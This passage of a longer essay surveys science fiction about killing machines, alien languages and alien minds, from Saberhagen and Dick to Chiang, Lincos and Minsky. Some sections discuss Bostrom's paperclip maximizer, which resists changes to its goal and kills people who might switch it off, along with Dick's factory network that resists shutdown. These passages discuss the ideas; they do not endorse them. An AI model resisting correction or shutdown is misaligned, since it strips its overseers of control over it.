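Their tactics are harder to predict. The men in the first story believe that the random decay of atoms in a radioactive block chooses each machine's plan of battle, so that nobody could foresee it even in theory. This makes a Berserker unpredictable, like a roulette wheel, but not incomprehensible. Saberhagen is less definite about whether the machines are conscious. The first story calls the Berserker's war unconscious, but the blurb for his collection *The Early Tales* describes the computers that guide the machines as self-aware.

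### "Fortress Ship"

Saberhagen thought of the Berserkers on the spur of the moment because he needed an enemy for a puzzle story, *Without a Thought* (1963), which the magazine *Worlds of If* first published as "Fortress Ship". The Berserker in it is nearly as wide as New Jersey and has just spent two days reducing a planet's surface to dust and steam. Attacking a Berserker takes three human ships, and only two have arrived. Del Murray's only companion in the smaller ship is Newton, an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs.

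The Berserker has a weapon that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, and the victim doesn't notice the loss. It works for about two hours, and then the machine has to switch it off for about as long. When Del feels it coming, he has Newton restrain him in his chair and take the ship through a memorised series of evasive moves. Newton will free him only when he recites part of the Gettysburg Address, a passage too long for anyone to recite while the weapon is affecting them.

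The Berserker lets its first chance to attack go by. Then it radios Del to offer a game of simplified checkers on a small board, in which it will always move first. The commander of the other ship guesses that the game is a test of whether Del can still think. It seems to need a brain that can plan, so the Berserker can turn up the weapon during play and attack once it is sure Del is helpless.

Del works out every position Newton could face and draws the best move for each on a card, as an arrow Newton can follow. Then he and the commander both see the flaw in this plan: Newton would always make the same move in the same position, whereas a man makes mistakes, changes his strategy and improves as he goes along.

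Newton loses the first four games of the match. After a while he gets a draw, then loses and draws some more, until every game is a draw between two perfect players. The commander can't believe it, because his instruments show the weapon at full power. When the third ship arrives, the Berserker has to turn all its energy to the fight, and Del fires his missiles.

### How the boxes learn

Del explains afterwards that Newton couldn't learn the game, so he set up Newton's toys to learn it instead. Newton loves sorting coloured beads into little boxes. Del took about two hundred of the boxes and pasted on each a diagram of one position, with a different coloured arrow for each move Newton could make. He put six beads of each colour in each box. To make a move, Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and follows the arrow of that colour. He leaves the bead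 out until the game is over, and if he has lost, he throws away every bead he used.

Suppose a box offers two moves, blue and orange, and orange always loses. At first Newton draws orange half the time. After three losses through orange, the box holds six blue beads and three orange ones, so he draws orange a third of the time. After six losses he can't draw it at all, though nothing aboard the ship knows why orange was a mistake.

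The rule is crude, because Newton also throws away the beads for any good moves he made in a lost game. A blunder at the end therefore counts against a sound opening, though with six beads of each colour, a good move can survive a few undeserved penalties. The learning also looks too quick, since Saberhagen mentions about seven losses before most games are draws, and it takes six just to clear one bad colour from one box.

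The Berserker's test works only if improving at a game requires a mind that can plan. The boxes improve because losing moves disappear from them, much as natural selection produced the flies' skill on Regis III. Any examiner who judges minds by what they do, human or Berserker, has the same problem.

### Gardner's matchboxes

Saberhagen doesn't seem to have named a source for the boxes, but a very likely one is Martin Gardner's *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play and to win*, his *Scientific American* column for March 1962, ten months before the story. Gardner describes MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie, a biologist in Edinburgh, had made from three hundred matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Michie removed a bead from each box used in a lost game, as Newton does, but he also added one to each box after a draw and three after a win. Boxes for the first move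 held four beads of each colour and boxes for the last held one, so a single loss ruled out a bad last move, while an opening move could lose several times before its beads ran out. MENACE was drawing consistently after twenty games. Michie gave up after 220, having lost eight of the last ten.

Gardner also designed a smaller machine, with only 24 boxes, for hexapawn, a game he invented with three pawns a side on a board of nine squares. After a loss, the player removes only the bead for the machine's last move. If a box runs out of beads, every move from that position must lose, so the machine resigns and the player removes the bead for the move before. In this way, the player works back from the end of the game to the first real mistake. Gardner's machine lost eleven of its first 36 games and played perfectly after that.

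Other details match the story too. Gardner shows a tiny version of checkers that a matchbox machine could learn, and says that chess is far beyond one even on the smallest possible board. Del says he's glad the Berserker didn't want to play chess, because he could never have rigged that up. Gardner also mentions learning machines that make choices by radioactive decay, and says most physicists think nobody could predict their choices even in principle. Del says the basic idea is a couple of centuries old, which would be about right if he got it from Gardner's column. This doesn't prove that Saberhagen had read the column, but it would be an odd set of coincidences if he hadn't.

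### Deadly probes and the silent sky

The Berserkers influenced one scientific argument. In 1983 David Brin, an American scientist and science fiction writer, published "The Great Silence", a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. *David Brin looks at space exploration and seti*, a page on his website, calls it the only scholarly review article on the search for such civilisations. One explanation Brin considered was "deadly probes", machines that travel between the stars, copy themselves and destroy civilisations. In *Xenology*, an essay on the same subject, he says the idea came from physics and science fiction, and gives Saberhagen's Berserkers as his example.

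An advantage of this explanation is that it needs only one civilisation to release deadly probes, perhaps by accident, and the silence would follow however many others there were. Many of the other explanations have to hold for every civilisation, for instance that they all lose interest in space travel or all destroy themselves first, because a single exception could have filled the galaxy with colonies or radio messages.

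Saberhagen's own machines wouldn't fit the facts, however, because life has existed on Earth for more than three billion years, and a Berserker that came here at any time would have destroyed it. Brin's version avoids this problem because its machines could ignore bacteria and dinosaurs and destroy a species shortly after it discovers radio. Our first broadcasts have travelled only about a hundred light years. A probe more than about fifty light years away couldn't yet have heard them and got here, so our survival so far is only weak evidence against such machines.

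### Dick's claws

Ten years before the first Berserker story, Philip K. Dick imagined killing machines that change their own design. In *Second Variety* (1953), the United Nations side is losing a long war with the Soviet Union until its engineers produce the claws, metal spheres with spinning blades that find people by their warmth. UN soldiers wear a wrist tab that gives off radiation and disables any claw nearby. Nobody wants to go near the claws, so the army leaves their repair and redesign to the automatic underground factories that make them.

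The factories begin to make robots that look human, including a wounded soldier with a crutch and a small boy called David with a teddy bear. Soldiers bring them into their bunkers out of pity, and the robots let the others in. Lead linings protect the robots from the radiation tabs, so they kill soldiers on both sides.

Number plates on two wrecked robots identify the soldier as the first variety and David as the third, so there must be a second that nobody has recognised. Major Hendricks, an American, hides in a cellar with two Soviet soldiers, Klaus and Rudi, and a young woman named Tasso. Klaus shoots Rudi, claiming he is the second variety, but Rudi turns out to be human. Later Tasso shoots Klaus, who flies apart into gears. Hendricks is badly injured, so he tells Tasso how to find the secret base on the Moon and lets her take the only rocket. He then finds from Klaus's plate that Klaus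 was the fourth variety. When a group of robots comes over the hill with several identical Tassos among them, it is clear that Tasso is the second.

The claws succeed because they understand human feelings well, though they don't share them. David is effective because, as Klaus puts it, "Soldiers are suckers for children." Klaus, who is a claw himself, avoids suspicion partly by calling the claws "machines with one purpose".

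Hendricks wonders whether the claws are a new species that will show its real abilities once no people are left, and Rudi replies that they are only machines with a job. At the end, Hendricks realises that Tasso's variety must have designed the powerful bomb she threw at the Davids for use against the other varieties. Killing people may still be the claws' only purpose, with each variety treating the others as competitors, or each variety may now be fighting for itself.

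Unlike the machines in "Second Variety," a Berserker keeps the same command for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to protect its goal makes this more plausible, since a machine with the goal of destroying all life has reason to give its copies the same goal. But the argument applies only if the machine that designs the copies is itself an agent with that goal. The factories in "Second Variety" may simply produce whatever gets into bunkers, without checking that each new model has the old purpose.

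### Factories that will not stop

In Dick's *Autofac* (1955), an institute set up a network of automatic factories during a world war to supply the population, not to kill. The war has ended, but it wiped out the knowledge of how to give the network new orders. Driverless trucks keep delivering food, clothes and razor blades to the survivors. The network has already used up half a dozen basic minerals, and its search teams are looking for more.

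The survivors want to run their own industry, so three men try to get the network's attention. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They load the goods back on, and the truck dumps them again. Finally they spit out the milk in front of the truck and write on the complaint form that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The word isn't in the factory's vocabulary, so the factory sends a talking machine to ask what it means.

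O'Neill, the leader of the three, tells this machine to shut the network down. It replies that the network will shut down when its production merely duplicates production elsewhere, and at present there is none. This is a sensible rule for an emergency service, which ought to continue until people can supply themselves. But the network has all the equipment for making milk and is digging up the raw materials for everything else, so it leaves people little chance to start the production that would shut it down.

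O'Neill then learns that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, and he builds a heap of it where their territories overlap. Their machines fight over it, the factories bring in allies, and the whole network switches to making weapons. It suspends all deliveries to people, even though supplying them was the only reason the factories needed tungsten. More than a year later, the settlements are living in near barbarism and the factories are in ruins.

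O'Neill goes down into the wreck of the Kansas City factory to look for salvage and finds something still running on the lowest level. According to History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication*, the factory shoots out a torrent of metal seeds, and the network makes miniature replicas of its factories. The same page suggests that John von Neumann's 1948 theory of self-reproducing automata may have influenced Dick.

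### Paperclips

Bostrom gave the best-known example of a machine with one purpose in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers making a serious mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, a machine much cleverer than any human. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, an example he chose to be completely arbitrary. The machine turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

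Yudkowsky had already described the same pattern in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), an online document on designing a safe artificial mind. In his example, people ask a machine to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence credits a similar example to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders.

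In March 2003 Yudkowsky also wrote about a machine that makes endless paperclips, in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He said this seems stupid to us only because we judge it by human values. It isn't clear whether he or Bostrom thought of paperclips first.

A paperclip maximizer, as people now call such a machine, could kill as many people as a Berserker, but as a by-product of gathering resources rather than as its goal. A Berserker would ignore a lifeless planet full of iron, while a paperclip maximizer would head straight for it. If people lived there, the maximizer would kill them because it could use the ground they lived on, or because they might try to switch it off. Instrumental convergence predicts this danger for machines with many different goals.

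The two machines would also leave different evidence. Berserkers that killed only radio users could explain Brin's silent sky, but a paperclip maximizer that had spread through the galaxy would have used up the Earth long ago.

"Autofac" is therefore a closer precursor of the paperclip maximizer than the Berserker stories or "Second Variety". Like the maximizer, Dick's network does harm by collecting raw materials for a harmless purpose, and it resists people who try to stop it. This resemblance does not establish influence. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky appears to have credited Dick, and anyone who thinks about an automatic factory with no good reason to stop could arrive at the same idea.

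Dick's factories also differ from Bostrom's machine in purpose and intelligence. They exist to supply people, so they never set out to use up the settlements themselves. They are also stupid. The talking machine admits that it is "not capable of conceptual thought", and O'Neill outwits the network with a nonsense word and a heap of scrap. A superintelligence would see through both tricks, so they wouldn't save the people in Bostrom's example. But his example also needs a machine that could understand every objection to paperclips and still go on making them, a combination that is possible according to the orthogonality thesis.

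## Languages that change thought and time in Delany and Chiang, 1966 to 1998

In Samuel R. Delany's novel *Babel-17* (1966) and Ted Chiang's *Story of Your Life* (1998), people who learn a new language start to think as its speakers do, unlike the Berserkers, who learn human languages without becoming any more human. Delany's heroine learns a language that an enemy built as a weapon. Chiang's heroine learns the language of visiting aliens and begins to remember the future.

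### Linguistic relativity

In the weak form of the linguistic relativity hypothesis, the language people speak influences how they think. In the strong form, which the psychologist Steven Pinker calls linguistic determinism (quoted in Casasanto 2008), language fixes the categories they can think in. The government in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* relies on the strong form when it removes words for rebellious ideas from the language so that nobody can have those ideas.

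The hypothesis is usually named after the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, whose most famous example concerned time. He claimed that Hopi, a language of Arizona, had no words or grammatical forms for what we call time, and that its speakers had no notion of time as a smooth flow. But in 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published a long book documenting Hopi expressions for time.

Evidence from colour also counts against the strong form. The Dani of New Guinea had only two colour words but learned the English colour categories with little trouble. According to Boroditsky's *Does Language Shape Thought?* (2001), researchers gave up the strong form long ago, partly because of this result.

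### *Babel-17*

In Delany's novel, someone is sabotaging the Alliance, one side in an interstellar war, and each attack comes with a burst of radio messages in what the military takes for a code. Rydra Wong, a poet and linguist, realises that it is a language and learns it while looking for the saboteurs.

Babel-17 packs a lot of information into very short words. When Wong wakes up tied down in a web, she thinks of it in Babel-17, and from the word she learns the stresses in each knot and where the threads are weakest. She breaks them there and gets free. Delany also mentions an alien people, the Çiribians, whose culture is based on heat. They have no word for house or home, so a sentence about protecting homes takes them three quarters of an hour to say. But one of them can describe a power station in nine short words, well enough for another to build an exact copy.

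Good notation does make thinking faster. Long division, for example, is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. But a speaker can't learn anything from choosing a word that she didn't need to know to choose it. We could replace the word "bridge" with words that gave the load on every girder, but we would have to measure the loads before we knew which word to use. Wong must therefore have noticed the weak points before she could name the web correctly. At most, her new vocabulary could have trained her to look for them, which would be the weak kind of influence that language can have on thought.

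Babel-17 also has no word for "I". Wong meets a man known as the Butcher, who has lost his memory and has no concept of "I" or "you". When she tries to teach him the two words, he calls himself "you" and her "I". He turns out to be an Alliance agent whose memory the enemy wiped before teaching him Babel-17.

Wong eventually works out how the language produces saboteurs. Without an "I", its speakers can't examine their own thoughts. Its word for the Alliance literally means "one who has invaded", so they can't think of the Alliance except as an enemy. The language builds a second personality that wants to destroy the Alliance and hides from the speaker's ordinary self. Wong has been working against her own mission without knowing it.

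For this to work, a missing word must remove an ability, which is the strong form of the hypothesis. That seems unlikely, since a person without the word could still notice that one particular body hurts when hit. Using a word must also make people believe what it implies, but astronomers talk about sunrise without believing that the Sun goes round the Earth.

The hardest step is from belief to action. Delany compares Babel-17 to a computer language, but a computer language only lets people write instructions, and somebody still has to write them. Wong adds that speakers hypnotise themselves, in effect admitting that vocabulary and grammar are not enough. The plot only works if the language lessons also contain hidden brainwashing.

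Wong and the Butcher finally repair the language by adding what it lacks, call the result Babel-18, and expect to end the war with it. If Babel-17 had fully determined Wong's thoughts, she could not have noticed that anything was missing. A defender of the strong form could reply that she noticed because she also spoke English.

### The heptapods' two languages

The aliens in *Story of Your Life*, called heptapods by the humans, look like barrels on seven limbs, with seven eyes around the top. They stay in orbit and talk to people through 112 large screens that appear in fields around the world. The narrator, Louise Banks, is a linguist who works at one of the screens with a physicist, Gary Donnelly.

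Banks tells the army that nobody can learn an unknown language from recordings alone, because a learner has to ask questions. The scientists in Lem's *His Master's Voice* failed because they had nobody to ask. Banks points to herself and says "human", records the fluttering sound a heptapod makes when it points to itself, and plays the sound back to see whether the heptapod agrees. This works well because the heptapods are patient teachers.

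The heptapods' spoken language, which Banks names Heptapod A, is odd but manageable. Its words can come in almost any order, and its speakers put clauses inside clauses more deeply than people can understand. English speakers can just about follow "The mouse the cat caught escaped", but hardly anyone can follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although it obeys the same rule.

Heptapod B, the written language, doesn't represent speech. Banks compares it to the sign for "not allowed", a circle with a diagonal line, which people can understand without putting it into words. When the strokes for "heptapod" and "hears" are parallel, the heptapod is hearing something, and when they are perpendicular, something hears the heptapod. Changing the curve of certain strokes adds the meaning "clearly". A long sentence is a single tangled design, and readers can start almost anywhere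 in it.

Banks asks a heptapod to let her watch it write. It writes that its planet has two moons of different sizes, that the air is mostly nitrogen, argon and oxygen, and that water covers fifteen twenty-eighths of the surface. She stops the video after the first stroke, a single wavy line. In the finished sentence, this line helps distinguish oxygen from other elements, marks the comparison between the moons' sizes, and forms the backbone of the sign for "ocean". The heptapod must have known the layout of the whole sentence before it started to write.

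This takes remarkable planning but no mysterious knowledge of the future, because the heptapod controls the message it is planning. An English speaker who begins a sentence with "either" already expects to say "or". The heptapod plans in the same way, but much further ahead and very fast.

Meanwhile, the heptapods don't respond to the physicists' geometry, algebra or demonstrations of acceleration. Then a team in Illinois shows them Fermat's principle, a seventeenth-century law about light, and they repeat it back at once. Quantities we define with advanced calculus are elementary to them, but they need very strange mathematics to define something as simple as velocity. The physicists eventually prove that the two systems of mathematics are equivalent.

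### The quickest path from air to water

According to Fermat's principle, light travelling between two points takes the quickest path. Donnelly adds that it sometimes takes the slowest, so it is more exact to say that the travel time is at an extreme. In a billionth of a second, light travels about 30 centimetres in air and about 22.5 centimetres in water.

Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above a pond. A fish is 4 metres below the surface and 7 metres away horizontally. Light from the lamp could enter the water at any point in between, and its travel time depends on which:

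| Distance from lamp to entry point, measured along the surface | Path in air | Path in water | Total length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m (straight line) | 4.24 m | 5.66 m | 9.90 m | 39.28 ns |
| 4 m | 5.00 m | 5.00 m | 10.00 m | 38.89 ns |
| 5 m | 5.83 m | 4.47 m | 10.30 m | 39.31 ns |
| 7 m (directly above the fish) | 7.62 m | 4.00 m | 11.62 m | 43.16 ns |

The quickest path enters the water at 4 metres. The straight line is the shortest path, but it takes longer because more of it is under water. Entering directly above the fish keeps the underwater part as short as possible, but makes the whole path much longer.

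Snell's law, the usual textbook rule, gives the same answer without using travel time. The sine of the ray's angle from the vertical in air, divided by the sine of its angle in water, equals the speed in air divided by the speed in water. For the path that enters the water at 4 metres, the sine in air is 4/5, since the ray covers 4 metres horizontally in a 5-metre path, and the sine in water is 3/5. Their ratio is 4/3, the same as the ratio of the speeds, 30 to 22.5.

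The two rules agree because, on the quickest path, moving the entry point slightly must add as much time in air as it saves in water. Otherwise, a small move one way or the other would be quicker. If the entry point moves 1 millimetre further from the lamp, the path in air lengthens by 1 millimetre times the sine of the angle in air, and the path in water shortens by 1 millimetre times the sine of the angle in water. Setting the time lost equal to the time saved gives Snell's law.

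### A cause or a goal

Snell's law has an ordinary causal explanation. Light is a wave, and when it meets the water at an angle, one side enters first and slows down while the other side is still moving fast, so the wave turns. A car turns the same way when one front wheel runs into sand.

Fermat's principle sounds more like an instruction for the light to reach the fish as quickly as possible. Banks points out that the light would have to know its destination before it set off, because a path can only be the quickest to a particular place. Donnelly tells her that nearly every law of physics can be stated this way. Chiang bases the heptapods' way of thinking on these versions of the laws. Humans notice events one after another and explain each by what came before it, while heptapods experience events all at once and see a purpose in the whole.

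The light doesn't need to know anything. A lamp shines in every direction, and most of its rays miss the fish. The ray that leaves at about 53 degrees from the vertical happens to hit it. If we choose the fish as the destination, we can say that this ray took the quickest path there, but we could say the same of a ray that hit a stone.

Quantum physics explains why light behaves as though it had compared the paths. Roughly, every possible path contributes something. Moving the entry point 10 centimetres from 4 metres changes the travel time by only about 0.004 nanoseconds, but moving it from 5 to 5.1 metres changes it by about 0.09. Light waves along paths very close to the quickest one therefore arrive in step and reinforce one another, while waves along other paths cancel out. In his notes on the story, reprinted in *‘Story Of Your Life’ Is Not A Time-Travel Story*, Chiang says he left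 out the quantum account because he preferred the "metaphoric possibilities" of the older one.

A bigger problem for the premise is that Fermat's principle doesn't predict where light will end up. It gives the path only when both ends, the lamp and the fish, are already given. A mind that found this kind of physics natural would still have to learn where the fish is in some other way. The physics therefore makes it quite conceivable that aliens reason very differently from us and are still right about the world, but it doesn't support the idea that they would know the future.

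### Remembering the future

As Banks becomes fluent in Heptapod B, she stops thinking in an inner voice and starts to see its signs in her mind. She compares this to the experience of a friend, the hearing son of deaf parents, who often thought in sign language. Premises and conclusions start to seem interchangeable to her. Her memory then comes to cover about fifty years, from her first meetings with the heptapods to her own death.

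Banks tells the story on the night she and Donnelly conceive their daughter and addresses it to the daughter, which is why she says things like "I remember when you'll be a month old". The daughter will die at twenty-five in a climbing accident.

*'Story Of Your Life' Is Not A Time-Travel Story* argues that Banks cannot see the future, and that learning to see events as one fixed whole has instead changed her attitude to life and to her daughter's death. The essay is right that nothing she does alters what happens. But the rest of its reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because Banks knows how her daughter will die before the girl exists and says outright that she knows the future.

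Chiang addresses the obvious difficulty that someone who knew the future could act to prevent it. Banks imagines a woman reading a book that records everything that will ever happen. The woman reads that she will bet a hundred dollars on a certain horse, and decides not to. Such a book seems impossible, because it is supposed to be always right and yet she can contradict it. Banks suggests that knowing the future might make people feel obliged to do what they knew they would do. In a shop with Donnelly, Banks picks out a wooden salad bowl because she remembers it falling on her daughter, and feels she is acting on instinct.

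This removes the contradiction only for people who always want what they know will happen, and a single contrary reader would bring it back. It works better for the heptapods, whose motives, according to Banks, coincide with the purposes of history. They differ from us in motive as well as reasoning, because they never want anything that isn't going to happen. Banks's own change is harder to believe, since most parents who knew about their child's fatal climb would do anything to stop it.

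The heptapods still talk, although they already know what everyone will say. Banks explains that they use speech to make things happen. Wedding guests know the words of the ceremony in advance, but the couple are not married until someone says them.

### What experiments have found

Colour words provide one of the best-known tests of the weak form. Russian has one basic word for light blue, *goluboy*, and another for dark blue, *siniy*, where English speakers use one word for both. Kaplan points out in *My language limits my thoughts* that this difference in vocabulary doesn't by itself show that Russian and English speakers think differently.

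Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) measured how quickly people could tell shades of blue apart in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*. Volunteers saw one blue square above two others and picked the one below that matched it. Russian speakers were faster when the two shades fell on opposite sides of the border between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) than when both had the same name. English speakers showed no such advantage.

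Russian speakers lost their advantage in telling blues apart when they had to remember an eight-digit number at the same time, according to New Scientist's *Russian speakers get the blues*. A similar spatial task made no difference. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed their vision, remembering digits shouldn't have mattered. It seems more likely that they were silently naming the colours and the digits interfered.

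Even this modest effect may not be reliable. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) found in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* that Russian speakers told colours apart faster when the colours fell on either side of the border between light blue and green, but not when they fell on either side of the border between the two blues.

Boroditsky's experiments are closer to Chiang's subject because they are about time. English speakers mostly talk about time as if it were horizontal, with good times ahead and hard times behind. Mandarin speakers do this too, but also often call earlier events "up" and later ones "down". Boroditsky tested 26 native English speakers and 20 native Mandarin speakers, all in English. They looked at pictures of objects arranged either horizontally or vertically, answered questions about them, and then judged as quickly as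 possible whether a statement such as "March comes earlier than April" was true.

The English speakers took 2,128 milliseconds on average after horizontal pictures and 2,300 after vertical ones. For statements with "earlier" or "later", the Mandarin speakers were faster after vertical pictures, at 2,347 milliseconds against 2,503. In another experiment, Boroditsky taught 70 English speakers to say things like "Nixon was president above Clinton". After 90 practice questions, they too were faster after vertical pictures, at 2,185 milliseconds against 2,262.

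Boroditsky concluded that language shapes habits of thought without determining them. Her last experiment suggests that the habits are fairly shallow, because one short lesson changed them. All the volunteers could answer the questions, and the differences in response time were less than a fifth of a second.

Other researchers then failed to get the same results. January and Kako (2007), in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity*, report six failed attempts to replicate the finding. Tse and Altarriba (2008), in *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English*, found that English speakers and Chinese–English bilinguals were both faster after vertical pictures, so the difference between the groups disappeared. Chen (2007), in *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?*, also failed to replicate the finding, and counted expressions in Chinese to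 show that horizontal ones are more common than vertical ones even there.

Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011) reply that the relevant comparison is between Mandarin and English, and vertical expressions are indeed more common in Mandarin. This is a fair answer to Chen's count but not to the failed replications. They acknowledge that the original method has given inconsistent results and report new evidence from a different task. A later review, *Do mandarin and English speakers think about time differently?*, covers both kinds of evidence and concludes that language and thinking about time may be related, but in a complicated way.

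Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic Relativity*, reviewed research on many other subjects, including motion, number and space. They found no support for the idea that language determines the basic categories of thought, but some support for the idea that it makes certain distinctions hard to ignore. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, a recent modelling paper, describes the debate over colour as ongoing. Dead Language Society, a newsletter about language, says the evidence for the weak form of linguistic relativity is "far less dramatic than any science fiction writer would want".

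Banks's change differs in kind from anything in these experiments. Even the strong form of linguistic relativity is about which thoughts people can have, and it doesn't imply that a language could give its speakers facts they have never learned, such as the date of a climbing accident. Banks's habit of thinking in shapes is believable, and perhaps so is her feeling that an argument has no direction. But Chiang invented her memories of the future, which no theory of language would predict.

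### Learning to think like an alien

Delany and Chiang both assume that humans can learn an alien way of thinking. This is broadly consistent with the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we would have no reason to call something a language if we could never translate it. In *Solaris*, by contrast, generations of scientists learn nothing about whether or how the ocean thinks.

In Chiang's story, humans can learn Heptapod B only to a limited extent. Donnelly gives up on it because it is too foreign for him. Banks says her mind is still partly human and sequential. She usually experiences the present one moment at a time and only occasionally glimpses the next half century all at once. With the heptapods gone, she doesn't expect any of the linguists to progress further.

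She also never finds out what the heptapods wanted. When asked why they have come, they say "to see" or "to observe". They never ask questions and won't trade, although they do exchange gifts. Their last gift describes a new class of superconductors, which researchers in Japan had just discovered. Banks knows in advance that this exchange will be the last, but not why the heptapods are leaving.

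## The case that any general intelligence can be understood, 1960 to 2011

Louise Banks learns the heptapods' languages by pointing at things and asking questions. This wouldn't work by radio with a planet in another star system, because a reply from even the nearest star would take more than eight years. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal therefore designed a language that aliens could learn from a broadcast alone. He published it in 1960 as *Lincos*, short for *lingua cosmica*.

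Freudenthal assumed that his listeners would think enough like us to follow the lessons. Over the next fifty years, several philosophers, scientists and novelists argued that we could understand any mind capable of general reasoning, at least given enough time. If they are right, and if Lem's ocean thinks, solaristics could eventually have succeeded.

### A language taught by radio

The first lessons in Lincos are about numbers. The sender transmits five pulses, then a new signal, then three pulses. After many examples with other numbers, the listener should guess that the new signal means "is greater than". The sender teaches signals for equality and addition in the same way. To teach the word for a second, the sender transmits a long tone and then a number, and the listener can time the tone.

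Freudenthal then writes scenes in which characters set one another problems. One asks another to solve 4*x* = 10 and gets the answer 10/4. The first replies with a new word, *mal*. When the second character changes the answer to 5/2, the first replies *ben*. Both answers are correct, so *ben* can't simply mean "true". The listener should gather that it expresses approval, and that the questioner prefers a fraction in its simplest form. Freudenthal thus uses arithmetic to give a first idea of what people want from one another.

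Any set of examples fits more than one rule. *Mal* might mean "bad", "try again" or "that number is too big". Further examples can rule out these misreadings, but there will always be others. Freudenthal relied on the listener to guess as a person would. He assumed his receivers would be like humans in their mental state and experiences, and admitted he wouldn't know how to communicate with anyone else. Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) avoids the problem because its aliens, who begin with prime numbers, suddenly turn out to speak English, as Simons complains.

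### Minsky's search through small machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried to explain why aliens would guess as we do. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that we will be able to converse with them, "provided they are motivated to cooperate". He means aliens who can solve new and hard problems quickly. This excludes corals, which build reefs bigger than a pyramid but don't solve problems, and evolution, which took about a trillion bird-years to discover flight when people needed a few hundred person-years. It would also exclude the flies of Regis III.

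Minsky's first argument is that every intelligent mind has limited space, time and materials. To manage them, it needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals. He imagines a critic asking why aliens couldn't perceive whole scenes at once instead of dividing them into things, and replies that a scene's fifty features could combine in about a quadrillion ways. An animal that remembered only whole scenes would never see the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience.

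Minsky's second argument, which he calls the sparseness principle, is that very simple ideas have no close neighbours, so any mind that tries simple ideas first will come across the same ones. He based this on a search through Turing machines, the idealised computers that Egan's carpets imitate. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed sets of rules from the smallest up and looked at what each machine did. They didn't get far, because on the usual way of counting there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three.

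They looked at the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most were soon repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that a mind would meet ordinary counting many times before it met a method that was similar but not identical, because such a method would turn up only among far more complicated machines.

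Changing one fact of arithmetic also changes many others. Minsky asks what would happen if 139 and 145 were the same number. Subtracting 139 from both makes 0 equal to 6, and then 4 plus 5, which is 9, must also equal 3. Number systems that wrap around like this exist, as on a clock face, but a farmer couldn't use one to keep track of a large flock. As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, but every attempt failed.

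If Minsky is right, a listener to Freudenthal's broadcast would settle on "is greater than" because it is the simplest rule that fits the examples, which is also why the sender chose it. Minsky suspected that the sparseness of simple ideas would make even the social scenes in Lincos understandable.

Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak", and his search is limited evidence for such a broad claim. He doesn't report how many machines counted, and he takes his failure to find rival methods as evidence that they are rare. Evolution also doesn't search through lists of Turing machines. Which ideas are simplest for a mind depends partly on what it has to build them from, and a nervous system has very different parts from a Turing machine. In a 1987 essay that Simons quotes, the novelist and physicist Gregory Benford imagines sea creatures that can tell whether one thing is bigger than another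 without dividing either into countable pieces. The laws of flowing water would be as obvious to them as falling is to us. Such creatures might still need to count their young, but Minsky's search doesn't prove that they would.

Minsky also accepts that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. He thinks communication might not be feasible with aliens that had evolved far beyond any concern with survival. His argument therefore supports a shared arithmetic well, but shared politics or jokes much less.

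### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion without any assumptions about how alien minds develop. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, a lecture published in 1974, Davidson (1973) attacks the idea that two groups could have such different concepts that neither could express the other's thoughts. He assumes that people whose concepts differ this much must have languages that nobody can translate into each other.

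Suppose explorers hear creatures buzzing and announce that the buzzing is a language no human could ever translate. Calling a buzz a statement means saying that the creature believes something and intends its hearers to recognise this. Such beliefs and intentions are quite specific, as when a person says, in Davidson's example, that perseverance keeps honor bright. The explorers couldn't credit a creature with a belief like that unless they could put its buzz into their own words. Without any translation, they have no grounds for calling the buzzing speech, and it might be how the creatures cool their wings.

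Davidson considers a way around this. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, even if Plutonian were too remote from English for us to translate directly. He answers that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and if a Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. This answer seems too quick. If our understanding of Saturnian had served us well in a thousand other conversations, one surprising remark would be a poor reason to doubt it.

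Davidson holds that even a partial failure to translate has limits. A translator must first assume that speakers are right about most of the ordinary things around them, because otherwise the translator cannot match what they say with anything. The translator can then identify differences of belief only against a large background of agreement. According to *Conceptual schemes* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs.

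The argument fits some of the stories quite well. Bakhoûn can treat the signs of the Xipéhuz as a language because he has deciphered a few of them. Linear A hasn't been translated, but it isn't a counterexample, because nobody has shown that it can't be. But Lem's ocean never speaks, so the argument, which is about languages, doesn't apply to it.

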